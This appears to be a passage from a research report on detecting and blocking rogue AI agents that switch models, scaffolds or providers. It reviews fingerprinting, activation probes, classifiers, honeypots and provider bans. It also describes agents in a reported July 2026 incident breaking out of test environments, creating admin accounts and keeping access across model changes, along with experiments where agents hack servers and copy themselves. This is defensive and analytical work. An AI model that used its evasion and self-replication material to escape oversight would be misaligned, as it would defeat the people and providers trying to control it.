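| Questions to the model | The model's answers | Usually a match | Often missed | Names the new model if it is on the list |
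| Style and behaviour | Text or actions the agent leaves behind | Often a match | May look like a different model | Names the new model if it is on the list |
| Planted fingerprint | A mark planted before release, and the model's answers | Match | Often a match, unless somebody removes it | No match |
| Text watermark | The secret key and enough text | Match if the operator's software applies it | The same | No match |

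An agent can evade all six methods by changing its model. Even when a method correctly identifies the new model, the defender has no evidence that the agent running on it is the same one that ran on the old model.

### A correct match may still mean very little

Suppose that 1,000 rogue agents run a certain open-weight model, and that 1,000,000 lawful copies of it are also running. A defender has a perfect recogniser, which flags every copy of this model and nothing else. It flags 1,001,000 systems, of which 1,000 are rogue:

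1,000 ÷ 1,001,000 ≈ 0.1%

Lawful systems therefore trigger about 999 of every 1,000 alarms. This is a base-rate problem, because the result depends mostly on how rare rogue agents are. A better recogniser cannot fix it, since this one already identifies the model without error, and lawful copies match just as well as rogue ones.

*FLIPS* (2026) is one attempt to identify single instances of a model. But two exact copies with the same settings and the same input produce the same range of answers, so investigators can't tell a lawful copy from a rogue one by the model alone. They need other evidence, such as the agent's identity files, the accounts it uses or what it does to other people's computers.

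Other evidence must be strong to make up for the low base rate. The odds that a flagged system is rogue start at 1 to 1,000. If the defender also knows that the system scans strangers' networks, and rogue agents do this 100 times as often as lawful ones, the odds rise to 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance. Reaching even odds would take a sign that is 1,000 times as common among rogue agents as among lawful ones. The identification would then rest entirely on that sign, which would be just as useful for finding an agent that ran a different model.

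A fingerprint match is stronger evidence that an agent is rogue when its model is rare. If only 50 lawful users had the same modified version as the 1,000 rogue agents, about 95% of the matches would be rogue. This could happen if a self-copying agent carried its own altered weights from machine to machine. A defender would first have to catch one such agent and fingerprint it. An agent that downloaded a standard model on each new machine would not have such a distinctive fingerprint.

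### Stolen closed weights

The best case for a defender is a closed model whose weights have been stolen or that has copied itself out. The developer knows everywhere the model is allowed to run, so any true match elsewhere is illegitimate, whatever the agent is doing. The developer also has the original weights and can therefore use white-box methods, which are the most robust to modifications.

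Leaks of this kind have already happened, although people rather than agents were behind them. Nasery and colleagues mention miqu-1-70b, which an anonymous user published on Hugging Face in 2024 and which turned out to be a company's internal model that had been shared privately with early users. That same year, outsiders used black-box fingerprinting to show that a model called Llama3-V was derived from someone else's without credit, and Llama3-V's developers eventually withdrew it. Both models were publicly available, but a rogue agent's model probably would not be.

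A search for hidden copies would also produce mostly false alarms, because so few servers would hold one. Suppose that defenders could examine the models on 1,000,000 servers, and that ten of these held altered copies of the stolen weights. A fingerprint with SELF's measured accuracy would probably find nine or ten of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 10,000 innocent servers. Only about 0.1% of the alarms would be correct, as in the example of the open-weight model. Unlike in that example, the errors come from the recogniser, so defenders can reduce them. They can set a stricter threshold, or use the fingerprint only on machines that are already suspicious for another reason, such as an unusually large transfer of data. The developer can then compare the weights directly, which is practical for a few machines. A hash would raise practically no false alarms, but would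 find only unaltered copies.

An agent running on stolen weights could evade recognition by switching to an open-weight model. But it would lose the capability that made the weights worth stealing, and if its goals were in those weights, it would have a reason not to switch. Recognizing stolen weights can therefore still be useful.

### Tracing an origin and grouping incidents

Fingerprints can also help investigators after an attack has been discovered. The base-rate problem is much smaller then, because they are no longer picking one rogue agent out of a thousand lawful ones.

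Investigators who identify the model behind an agent can work out whom to ask for records. If a closed model wrote the commands in a break-in and nobody has stolen its weights, its developer or a company licensed to sell access has a record of the queries. If the model is open-weight, the agent may have used any of several providers or its own hardware, so identifying the model narrows the search less.

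Investigators can also use the model and scaffold to judge whether incidents are related, but identifying them currently often depends on luck. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek and the scaffold as Hermes Agent only because the attacker had accidentally exposed logs and configuration files. Pasquini and colleagues' own decoys have since recorded a few real attack attempts from the internet. In one, the team identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running on DeepSeek's own scaffold, neither of which had been part of their experiments. They hope to run a larger network of decoys to track which models and scaffolds attackers use over time.

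A shared model is only weak evidence of a shared origin. If attackers used 15 models equally often, two unrelated attacks would still involve the same one about 7% of the time. If half of all attacks used one popular model and the rest were spread evenly over the other 14, this would rise to about 27%. A shared scaffold adds some evidence, and a shared phrase or password from the identity files adds much more. Those files are most useful after an agent changes its model, because an investigator who sorted attacks only by model would count it as two agents.

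## Do classifiers, signatures and traps built for one model or framework work on others?

Detectors built for one model or framework often fail on another, and in several experiments they did no better than guessing. Training on examples from the new model or framework usually restored most of the lost accuracy, so switching may hide an agent only until defenders retrain their detectors. An agent can also avoid a model's refusals by switching models, and a provider's classifiers by switching providers. Traps depend less on the model, though some models fall for them more easily than others.

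### Refusals and activation monitors

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it many harmful requests and adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to decline them. The refusals therefore stay with the model in any scaffold, although the scaffold affects how much of a task the model sees at once. An agent that switches models gets the new model's refusals instead. There may be very few of these if the new model is an open-weight model whose safety training somebody has removed.

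A developer can also monitor a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a number learned from examples, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model holds internally, and later to monitor for misuse, partly because reusing activations takes less computation than running a second language model over the whole output.

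Suppose a model has only two activations, and a probe computes twice the first minus the second. A harmful request that produces the activations 3 and 1 scores 5. Another model may represent the same request as 1 and 3. The probe would score it −1 and miss it.

The same problem occurs in real models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares probes for four model families (Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4). Each probe worked well on its own model, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the similarity between any two probes was below 0.02, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, which is close to what random numbers would give. Even within a family, probes for the chat versions of Mistral and Llama reached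 AUROCs of only 0.72 and 0.70 on the base models those versions were trained from.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, had better results in the other direction. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The probes still worked, but they were partly detecting alarming wording, since they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

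Researchers have also translated between models by giving each one the same reference texts and describing any new text by how similar its activations are to those of the references. *Rift* (2026) uses 48 neutral prompts, so each text becomes a list of 48 similarities whichever model reads it. A deception probe then transferred between model families, though less reliably once the comparison controlled for text length. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct reached an AUROC of 0.78 on other models, compared with about 0.82 on its original model. In another test, probes transferred to one small Llama model did barely better than chance.

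Translation only helps a defender who can read the new model's activations. A provider can read them for every model it runs, so it may be able to transfer its monitors to a new model. Outsiders can't read the activations of the model behind a self-hosted agent.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a way around this. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reads other models' transcripts, and a probe on Qwen's activations looks for signs that the agent has encountered instructions planted by an attacker. This probe did about as well as probes on the activations of the models that wrote the transcripts. Such a monitor should still work after the agent changes models, as long as the defender still gets the transcripts. For a rogue agent, this usually means it has stayed with a cooperative provider.

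### Classifiers on the provider's servers

A provider can also run classifiers separate from its model. An input classifier checks each query before the model answers, an output classifier checks the answer before the customer receives it, and either can block the exchange.

Because these classifiers are separate programs, the provider can use the same ones for all of its models. If an agent switches between those models or changes its scaffold, the classifiers will still check its queries, though perhaps less accurately if they were trained on a different kind of text. If the agent moves to another provider, that company's classifiers check its queries instead. A self-hosted agent has no classifiers checking it unless whoever runs it installs some.

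### Signatures of a scaffold

Scaffolds leave traces of their own. A scaffold typically sends the model a standard set of instructions, describes its tools in a fixed format and takes a characteristic time between actions. A model provider can look for the instructions and tool descriptions in the queries it receives, while a website can observe only how the agent's browser behaves. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists several signs a website can check for, including a browser setting that automation tools often switch on, the identifiers of browser extensions, and forms that are filled in instantly.

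Signatures can be very accurate for frameworks that the defender already knows. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven web agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site. A classifier that used only typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students and from one another almost perfectly. Cloudflare's free bot protection fully blocked only one of the seven, probably because that agent identifies itself.

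Some of the telltale habits came directly from the frameworks' code. Skyvern, an open-source agent, enters most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters one by one, 10 milliseconds apart. An agent keeps such a habit when its model changes but loses it when its framework changes. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria did not design their classifier to identify agents absent from its training data. Even for known agents, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications, fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task it had not been trained on. Adding technical details of the browser raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97.

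*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) ran six web agents on test sites with various anti-bot defences. Some agents got past every defence, but traces in the network connection, the web requests and the browser still distinguished all six from people and from one another. Features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. An agent that changes framework therefore probably acquires a new signature, which defenders can learn once they have seen it.

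Changing the scaffold can also break a detector meant to recognise the model. *Known By Their Actions* identifies the model behind a web agent from what the agent does on a page. In one test, with six models on two frameworks, a classifier trained on one framework did little better than guessing on the other, but a classifier trained on both did well on both. Methods based on a model's answers or writing style were affected much less when Yan and colleagues and Pasquini and colleagues changed the scaffold. This may be because a scaffold determines which clicks are possible but leaves most of the wording to the model.

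Retraining the web-agent classifier on all 14 models in the main experiment took about three seconds. A defender would need more time to notice an unfamiliar framework and collect examples of it.

### Detecting misbehaviour across models

Signatures don't indicate whether an agent is doing anything wrong. The closest experiments on detecting misbehaviour use backdoored agents, which misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, and hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has planted in something they read. These agents were not rogue, and few of the experiments test whether a detector built for one model or framework works on another.

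Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, recorded 1,198 agent runs, half of them with a backdoor, across six models. Sanna trained a separate detector for each model, using features such as timing, the order of tool calls and the amount of data going in and out. The detectors were more than 90% accurate on their own models but no better than chance on the other five. Timing differed most between models, while the order of steps was more stable. A single detector trained on all six models was nearly as accurate as the separate detectors were on their own models.

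Sanna created the backdoored runs artificially, and the models ran on different companies' hardware, which may explain some of the timing differences. The combined detector was also tested only on the six models it had been trained on, so it might do worse on others.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that six of eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents reported no test on data from a second source. They then trained five kinds of detector on one collection of agent runs and tested them on another, where all five did about as well as guessing. Some had evidently learned quirks of the data rather than signs of hijacking. In the first collection, for example, the number "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs and only 5% of the hijacked ones.

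| Experiment | Measure | Guessing | Familiar conditions | New conditions | After training on the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanna: another model | Accuracy | 50% | 92.7% | 49.2% | 89.8% |
| *Known By Their Actions*: another scaffold | F1 | about 0.17 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Abbasi and colleagues: another collection of runs | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83–0.999 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.74–0.996 |

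Abbasi and colleagues' two collections differ in their tools and tasks as well as their models, so the last row does not isolate the effect of changing the model. Because a new scaffold may rename or replace tools, the team also tested the effect of unfamiliar tools separately. When they hid every tool's name from a detector that follows the sequence of calls, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The rate stayed at 5% to 7% for a version trained with some of the names missing, so defenders can apparently prepare a detector for some scaffold changes in advance.

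One monitor in the study, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It prompts a general-purpose language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. It was not trained on either collection and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the second.

AlignmentCheck still raised many false alarms. With an open-weight model as the judge, it caught 90% of the hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones. If 20 out of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would raise 18 correct alarms and about 170 false ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it would again raise about 18 correct alarms, but only about 37 false ones. Sanna's figures are similar. If 100 out of 10,000 daily sessions had a backdoor, his best detector would catch 93 and wrongly flag about 700 others.

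A more basic limitation of AlignmentCheck is that it compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and a rogue agent may have no user. If the agent's identity files tell it to spread, the monitor would detect no conflict between its instructions and its spreading.

### Traps for AI intruders

A trap can work without identifying the model or the scaffold. A honeypot is a fake computer or service that no legitimate user has a reason to visit, and a canary credential is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. Defensive prompt injection is a trap specifically for AI. The defender plants text where an intruder will read it, hoping a language model will obey it as an instruction.

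*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early system, a fake server that contains planted prompts and measures how quickly visitors respond. The method assumes that an ordinary bot can't answer a human-like question and that a human can't answer as fast as a language model. Mantis, another early system, described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), used planted instructions to disrupt an attacking agent. According to the paper, Mantis's success depends largely on whether the attacker's model can be modified to resist these instructions.

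These traps therefore rely on a weakness in the model. Switching models defeats them only if the new model lacks that weakness, and many models have shared it so far. *Honeyval* (2026) reports that honeypots run by language models fooled most of the hacking agents in its tests and kept them busy longer than a conventional honeypot did. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two out of ten attempts without decoys and in none of 30 attempts with them. Two thefts are too few to prove much, but the attacker also directed about 90% of its commands at the decoys.

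Stronger models seem to resist traps better. *AgentTrap* (2026) covers eight publicly available hacking agents, each on two models. One aim of its traps was to capture the key that an agent uses to pay for its model. This worked much more often on "Flash" models, which are smaller and cheaper, than on "Pro" models. In some cases where the trap failed, the model detected the attempt and refused to hand over the key. Switching to a more capable model could therefore make an agent less vulnerable to this trap.

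The position of a trap matters too. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested an agent running on a small local model with 9.7 billion parameters. The agent ignored every decoy it didn't need, found a real leaked key, and exported the protected records. The traps led to detection in 19 of 20 defended sessions, but prevented no measurable harm beyond what fixing the system's real weaknesses had already prevented. Ghifiardi concludes that a trap should be on the attacker's path rather than beside it. A decoy beside the path works only if the model happens to investigate it, whereas an intruder running on any model has to deal with a trap that blocks its way.

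In Ghifiardi's tests with groups of agents, the defence cut off those that used a fake credential within a minute of offering it, but one legitimate agent also used one. Honeypots have a low false-alarm rate only if honest users never touch them, and that assumption becomes less safe as more honest users send agents to do their work.

Companies can also put traps inside their own agents. *AgentShield* (2026) adds fake tools and fake credentials to an agent's toolset, and caught 90.7% to 100% of successful hijacks on commercial models. But a rogue agent chooses its own tools, so defenders can only place traps in the systems it visits.

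### Flaws in a shared framework

Developers patch agent frameworks quickly, so defenders who use security flaws to disable rogue agents would have to keep finding new flaws. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that many hacks had emerged against OpenClaw by March 2026. OpenClaw's code then had about 8,000 files and 4.7 million words, and according to the essay, very probably no human was familiar with all of it. More flaws are therefore likely to turn up.

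How useful a flaw is against rogue agents depends on how many of them run the vulnerable code. If 90% of them used one framework and 80% of those had the flaw, it would expose 72% of all rogue agents. If only 30% later used the framework and 20% of those were still unpatched, it would expose 6%.

Patches may reach rogue agents more slowly than lawful ones, because a rogue agent has no owner to install them. A fork made before the fix would also keep the flaw until somebody updated the fork. But a capable agent could update its own software.

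If defenders report a flaw in an agent framework, the developers can fix it for lawful users, but the fix also protects every rogue agent that installs it. If they keep it secret, criminals may find it too and use it against lawful agents. Exploiting the flaw would often mean breaking into an innocent victim's computer, which most defenders have no legal authority to do. Framework flaws are therefore a poor basis for a standing defence, although one could be very useful in an emergency if most rogue agents still ran the same code.

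### Detecting conduct instead

Some detectors use only behavior. For example, an online service doesn't need to know an agent's model or scaffold to flag it for opening hundreds of accounts in an hour, and switching either one does not reduce the number of accounts. But the same rule may also flag a school enrolling its pupils or a company testing its own sign-up page.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared simulated agents on a Windows computer with "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to an ordinary online service instead of a language model. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The paper's own detector, which also checks whether a program connects to a known AI service, flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most of its runs. The test covered only 12 agents on one computer, and the detector caught an agent in only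 about a third of scans when that agent was active intermittently.

The detector improved by checking the identity of the service against a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 addresses of AI services. This removed the false alarms but allowed some switches of service or model to evade detection. An agent that switches between services in the catalogue remains visible, but the detector would not count a service missing from the catalogue as AI, and a model running on the agent's own machine sends no outside traffic.

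False alarms do less damage when the conduct is against the rules. A service that forbids opening accounts in bulk can block everyone who does it, without working out who is a rogue agent, and let a legitimate user, such as a school, apply for an exception. This does not work for renting a server or sending queries to a model, because lawful agents routinely do both.

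## What does a block by a model provider achieve if the agent can switch models?

A model provider can stop an agent completely only if the agent has no other model to switch to. Otherwise, the agent loses whatever abilities the new model lacks. That loss may not matter for simple tasks, but it may remove most of the agent's chance of succeeding at hard ones.

Providers usually block a customer through its API key, a password that a program sends with every query so that the provider knows which account to charge. A provider can revoke a single key, or ban the account and disable all of its keys. It can also share indicators, such as email addresses, IP addresses or phrases from the agent's queries, so that other providers can search their own records for them.

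Changing the scaffold would not get the agent around such a block, because the new scaffold would have to send the same revoked key. Switching to another model from the same provider would not work either. The agent would need to use a model from a different provider, or it might open or steal another account with the same provider.

### When the model runs on its developer's computers

A developer has the most power over an agent that runs on the developer's own computers, as the agents in the July 2026 incident did. Their weights had never left OpenAI, so the company could stop the programs running the models and didn't have to track them down on the internet.

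According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day staff linked it to the intrusion, stopped the evaluation the agents were working on and began cutting the test machines off from the internet. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of research models that was mainly responsible and had locked away their weights. On 29 July, it shut down one more version, which had been handling a small amount of traffic.

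Even in this favourable case, the block came seven days after the intrusion had ended. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own servers, according to a statement that OpenAI (2026) first issued on 21 July. The block did stop the activity in OpenAI's own network, where agents had taken control of more systems as late as 19 July.

OpenAI could have responded earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route they had used. It resumed the evaluations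 on 7 July, and agents found another way to reach the internet within about two days.

Blocking a single model would not have been enough to stop the intrusion. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, took part, and one of them repeated an attack that agents on the research model had worked out. On 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to an internal service using keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, so the access survived the change of model. OpenAI closed it off with measures that worked whatever model an agent ran on. It removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, rebuilt the affected machines and initially refused all outgoing connections.

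Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that analysed the incident, to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the shutdown therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

Most providers would have less control over a rogue agent than OpenAI had. If the agent's scaffold runs outside the provider's systems, the provider can refuse its queries, but the agent keeps its memories, its money and any passwords it has collected.

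### What happened to malware that queries a model

The closest evidence of how outsiders respond to such blocks comes from human-written malware that queries a language model while it runs. Most of these programs are much simpler than agents, but they depend on a model in the same way.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program found by Google in June 2025 that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code and avoid detection by antivirus software. It always requested the newest version of Gemini, so it would have kept working after Google retired an older one. But every query relied on a key built into the program, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets linked to PROMPTFLUX. This prevented little immediate harm, because the program was unfinished and could not yet break into anything. It is unclear whether its developer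 moved to another provider.

A built-in key makes malware easy to stop, because revoking the key disables every copy at once. It also makes the malware easier to find. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro report in *LABScon25 Replay* that their team at the security company SentinelOne searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most of these files were harmless programs with leaked keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Such false alarms do less damage than most, because the owner of a leaked key would want the provider to revoke it anyway.

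The malicious program MalTerminal used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed it, so revoking its API key may not have stopped any attacks.

A Russian state group used the malware LAMEHUG, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in 2025 to collect documents and information about victims' computers. The malware got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face, probably with stolen API keys. Revoking a stolen key also cuts off the customer it belongs to, and the attackers may have others. They could also have used the same Qwen model through another company, and would then have lost no capability from the block.

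Google Threat Intelligence Group saw newer versions of LAMEHUG that hid their code and communicated with the operators differently. The operators were clearly still developing the malware, but these changes don't show that anyone had blocked them or that they had switched models.

PROMPTSPY, a later program that runs on Android phones, was better prepared for a block. It started with built-in Gemini keys, but its operators could replace them remotely without reinstalling it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that the developers had anticipated such countermeasures. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Revoking a key alone would have interrupted the program only until the operators supplied another.

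Other groups prepare for bans by holding many accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one China-linked group that pooled accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and another that tried to automate opening and cancelling premium accounts. If a group spreads its queries evenly over 20 accounts, banning one removes 5% of its capacity. If the accounts are with several companies, the group can also carry on after one company bans every account the group holds there.

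Some malware has no account of its own that a provider could ban. QUIETVAULT, which steals passwords and keys, used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more of them. A provider that noticed the queries would have had to block the victim. PromptLock, which Google lists as a proof of concept, gets its code from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. According to the security company SonicWall, PromptLock reaches the model through an interface compatible with Ollama, which is software for running models locally. OpenAI cannot revoke access to a copy that runs on someone else's machine.

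These cases are good evidence that operators plan for blocks, but much weaker evidence of what they do after being blocked, because none clearly documents an operator switching models in response.

### Measuring the cost of a switch

Palisade Research's replication experiment gives a rough idea of how much capability an agent would lose. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server, obtain its login details, and install a model and a scaffold there. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered queries.

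The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models could not, because their weights were on their developers' computers, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The last column of the table counts refusals as failures.

| Model | Type | Success, excluding refusals | Refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 81% (29 of 36) | 10% | 72% |
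| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 33% (12 of 36) | 56% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 33% (16 of 48) | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 19% (9 of 47) | 62% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 13% (4 of 31) | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 0% (0 of 25) | 4% | 0% |

How much switching models hinders an agent depends a great deal on whether it can fail without serious consequences. If an agent lost access to Claude Opus 4.6 and moved to Qwen3.6-27B, its success rate on this task, leaving refusals aside, would fall from 81% to 33%, so it would need three attempts on average instead of 1.2. If nobody noticed the failures, the agent would lose little but time. But if it had to succeed three times in a row, its chances would fall from about 52% to 4%.

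The new model may also refuse the work. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, so it did worse than Qwen3.6-27B when refusals are included. But a model's refusal rate can vary between targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second, and 78% of 421 against the third. Air and colleagues found that refusals were inconsistent and depended on how they presented the task.

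The percentages are imprecise because most come from a few dozen runs. GPT-5.4's 12 successes in 36 runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's lead is too large to be chance, but there are too few runs to tell whether GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B differ.

The targets were also weak. The researchers built each one as a web application with one easily exploited flaw, no further defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The agents knew the target's address in advance. All of the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company, but the experiment doesn't show whose performance would drop the most.

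The scaffold changed along with the model, which is a more serious problem for measuring how much an agent loses by switching models. Qwen3.5-122B ran on one public scaffold, the smaller Qwen models ran on another, and the closed models ran on a third that the researchers wrote. The closed models also did the whole job as a single agent, while the open-weight models had to start a second agent to do the copying so that they would not fill their context windows.

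Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of those 30. It might have done better on the closed models' scaffold, or it might have run out of room. The difference between 81% and 19% therefore measures a change of model and scaffold together. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run every model on every scaffold.

The scaffold could have a large effect. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. OpenAI was measuring the model's attempts rather than its skill, but the result is another reason not to attribute the whole difference in Palisade's experiment to the models.

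### What the next model inherits

Every model in Palisade's experiment started from nothing, but an agent that switches models keeps what it has already gained. In July, agents on OpenAI's third model could use the keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. A weaker model that takes over after a break-in may have only the remaining work to do, which can be much easier. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B, an older and fairly small model, copied itself in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target.

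The closed models' runs are an example of such a handover. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left a Qwen model and a scaffold running on the target. If Anthropic had then banned the account behind the attack, the Qwen copy would have kept running because it no longer depended on Anthropic. A ban before the copying finished would have had a much larger effect. But each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to install, and in the July incident OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after the intrusion had ended.

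The copy would still be less capable than the agent that installed it. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of its runs from a first copy and 6% of its runs from a second. Each stage used a different target, so we can't tell from these rates whether the copies had become worse. In a separate run, however, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three further machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no provider could have cut it off.

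### Is a block futile, or does it buy time?

A provider's block does little to stop an agent that performs simple tasks, because substitute models are easy to find. LAMEHUG, for example, needed a model only to write short commands for collecting files. An open-weight model with 32 billion parameters could do that in 2025, so losing access to the best closed model would make no difference to a program like this.

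A block delays an agent on tasks that only the best models can do. Suppose that an agent needs a closed model to find new flaws in well-defended systems, and that open-weight models will reach the same level six months later. If all the providers of models at that level refuse to serve the agent, it cannot do this work for about six months. Defenders can use that time to fix the flaws, perhaps with the help of the model that the agent has lost. If they don't, the agent will be able to attack the same flaws once open-weight models catch up.

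A block therefore sets the agent back by roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models, which recent estimates put at about three to seven months, depending on the skill and the models. As the lag shrinks, the agent loses less by switching and recovers the loss sooner. If the lag reached zero, a block would only put the agent to the trouble of moving. Blocks would become more useful if limits on chips made open-weight models fall further behind.

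Palisade's experiment shows how quickly closed models can lose their advantage over open-weight ones. Leaving refusals aside, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5, released that August, in none. By May 2026, three of the four open-weight models tested had done better than both. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs, close to the 16% for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only closed model tested that was clearly ahead of the best open-weight one.

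The open-weight models still had not caught up at hacking. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, compared with 58% for Qwen3.6-27B. When Claude Opus 4 failed to copy a model, it was mostly because it could not transfer the weights. An agent that switched from Claude Opus 4 to Qwen3.6-27B could therefore get better at copying a model but worse at breaking in.

Blocks are worth making even when they delay the agent only briefly, since revoking an API key takes the provider almost no effort. The main drawback is that the provider can no longer see what the agent is doing. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. It might have missed the information if it had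 banned the group immediately, and no provider would have seen the script if the group had moved to a model on its own computers.

A provider may therefore want to watch an agent briefly before blocking it. Whether this is wise depends on how much harm the agent could do in the meantime. In Palisade's tests, an hour was often enough for an agent to install a copy that could run without the provider.

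### What coordinated blocking adds

If each provider acts alone, an agent with several accounts can keep running as long as one of them stays open. Suppose it has accounts with five providers, and each has a 60% chance of detecting it, independently of the others. The chance that all five detect and block it is then 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the providers share detections and all block the agent as soon as one detects it, the chance that it loses every account is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%.

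Sharing also spreads mistakes. If each provider wrongly flags 1% of lawful customers, a lawful customer of all five would have about a 5% chance of losing every account. If the providers waited until two of them had flagged the same customer, then on the same assumptions they would still block the agent 91% of the time, but only about 0.1% of lawful customers. The true figures would be less favourable because real errors are unlikely to be independent. Providers may all misread the same unusual but lawful behaviour.

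The shared indicators must also remain useful when the agent changes models. In the July incident, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after a break-in to its own systems. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could then tell that they were investigating the same incident, and none of the evidence depended on which model the agents were running.

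The prompts inside a program can be useful in the same way. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched malware for embedded prompts as well as keys. Because a prompt is part of the program, it stays the same when the program queries another company's model, unless somebody rewrites it. Providers could likewise look for distinctive phrases from an agent's identity files.

Providers may also be able to detect groups that pool accounts, even though the pooling software combines traffic from many users and hides each user's pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers analyse network data associated with pooling services, which could reveal links between apparently separate customers.

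Coordination between providers would matter even more if Hyperdimensional is right that future groups of agents could combine models from different companies, such as Claude and DeepSeek models. Each provider could then see and block only its own part of the group, and the remaining agents would keep whatever the group had learned. Providers that compared records would have a better chance of recognising the whole group.

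But even if providers coordinate perfectly, the agent can still use the best model outside the arrangement. In Palisade's experiment, if Anthropic alone had blocked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, the agent could have moved to GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.6-27B, which both succeeded 33% of the time. If OpenAI had also blocked the agent, Qwen3.6-27B would still have been available, so OpenAI's participation would not have lowered the agent's success rate on this test.

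If another closed model had been as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a block by Anthropic alone would not have lowered the agent's success rate, but a joint block by closed-model providers would have lowered it from 81% to 33%. Coordination between these providers is therefore most valuable when several of them have models of similar strength and open-weight models are much weaker.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers could also block the agent. LAMEHUG reached its model through such a company, and an agent without powerful hardware would have to do the same. If these companies refused to serve it, the agent would have to find its own computers to run a model on.

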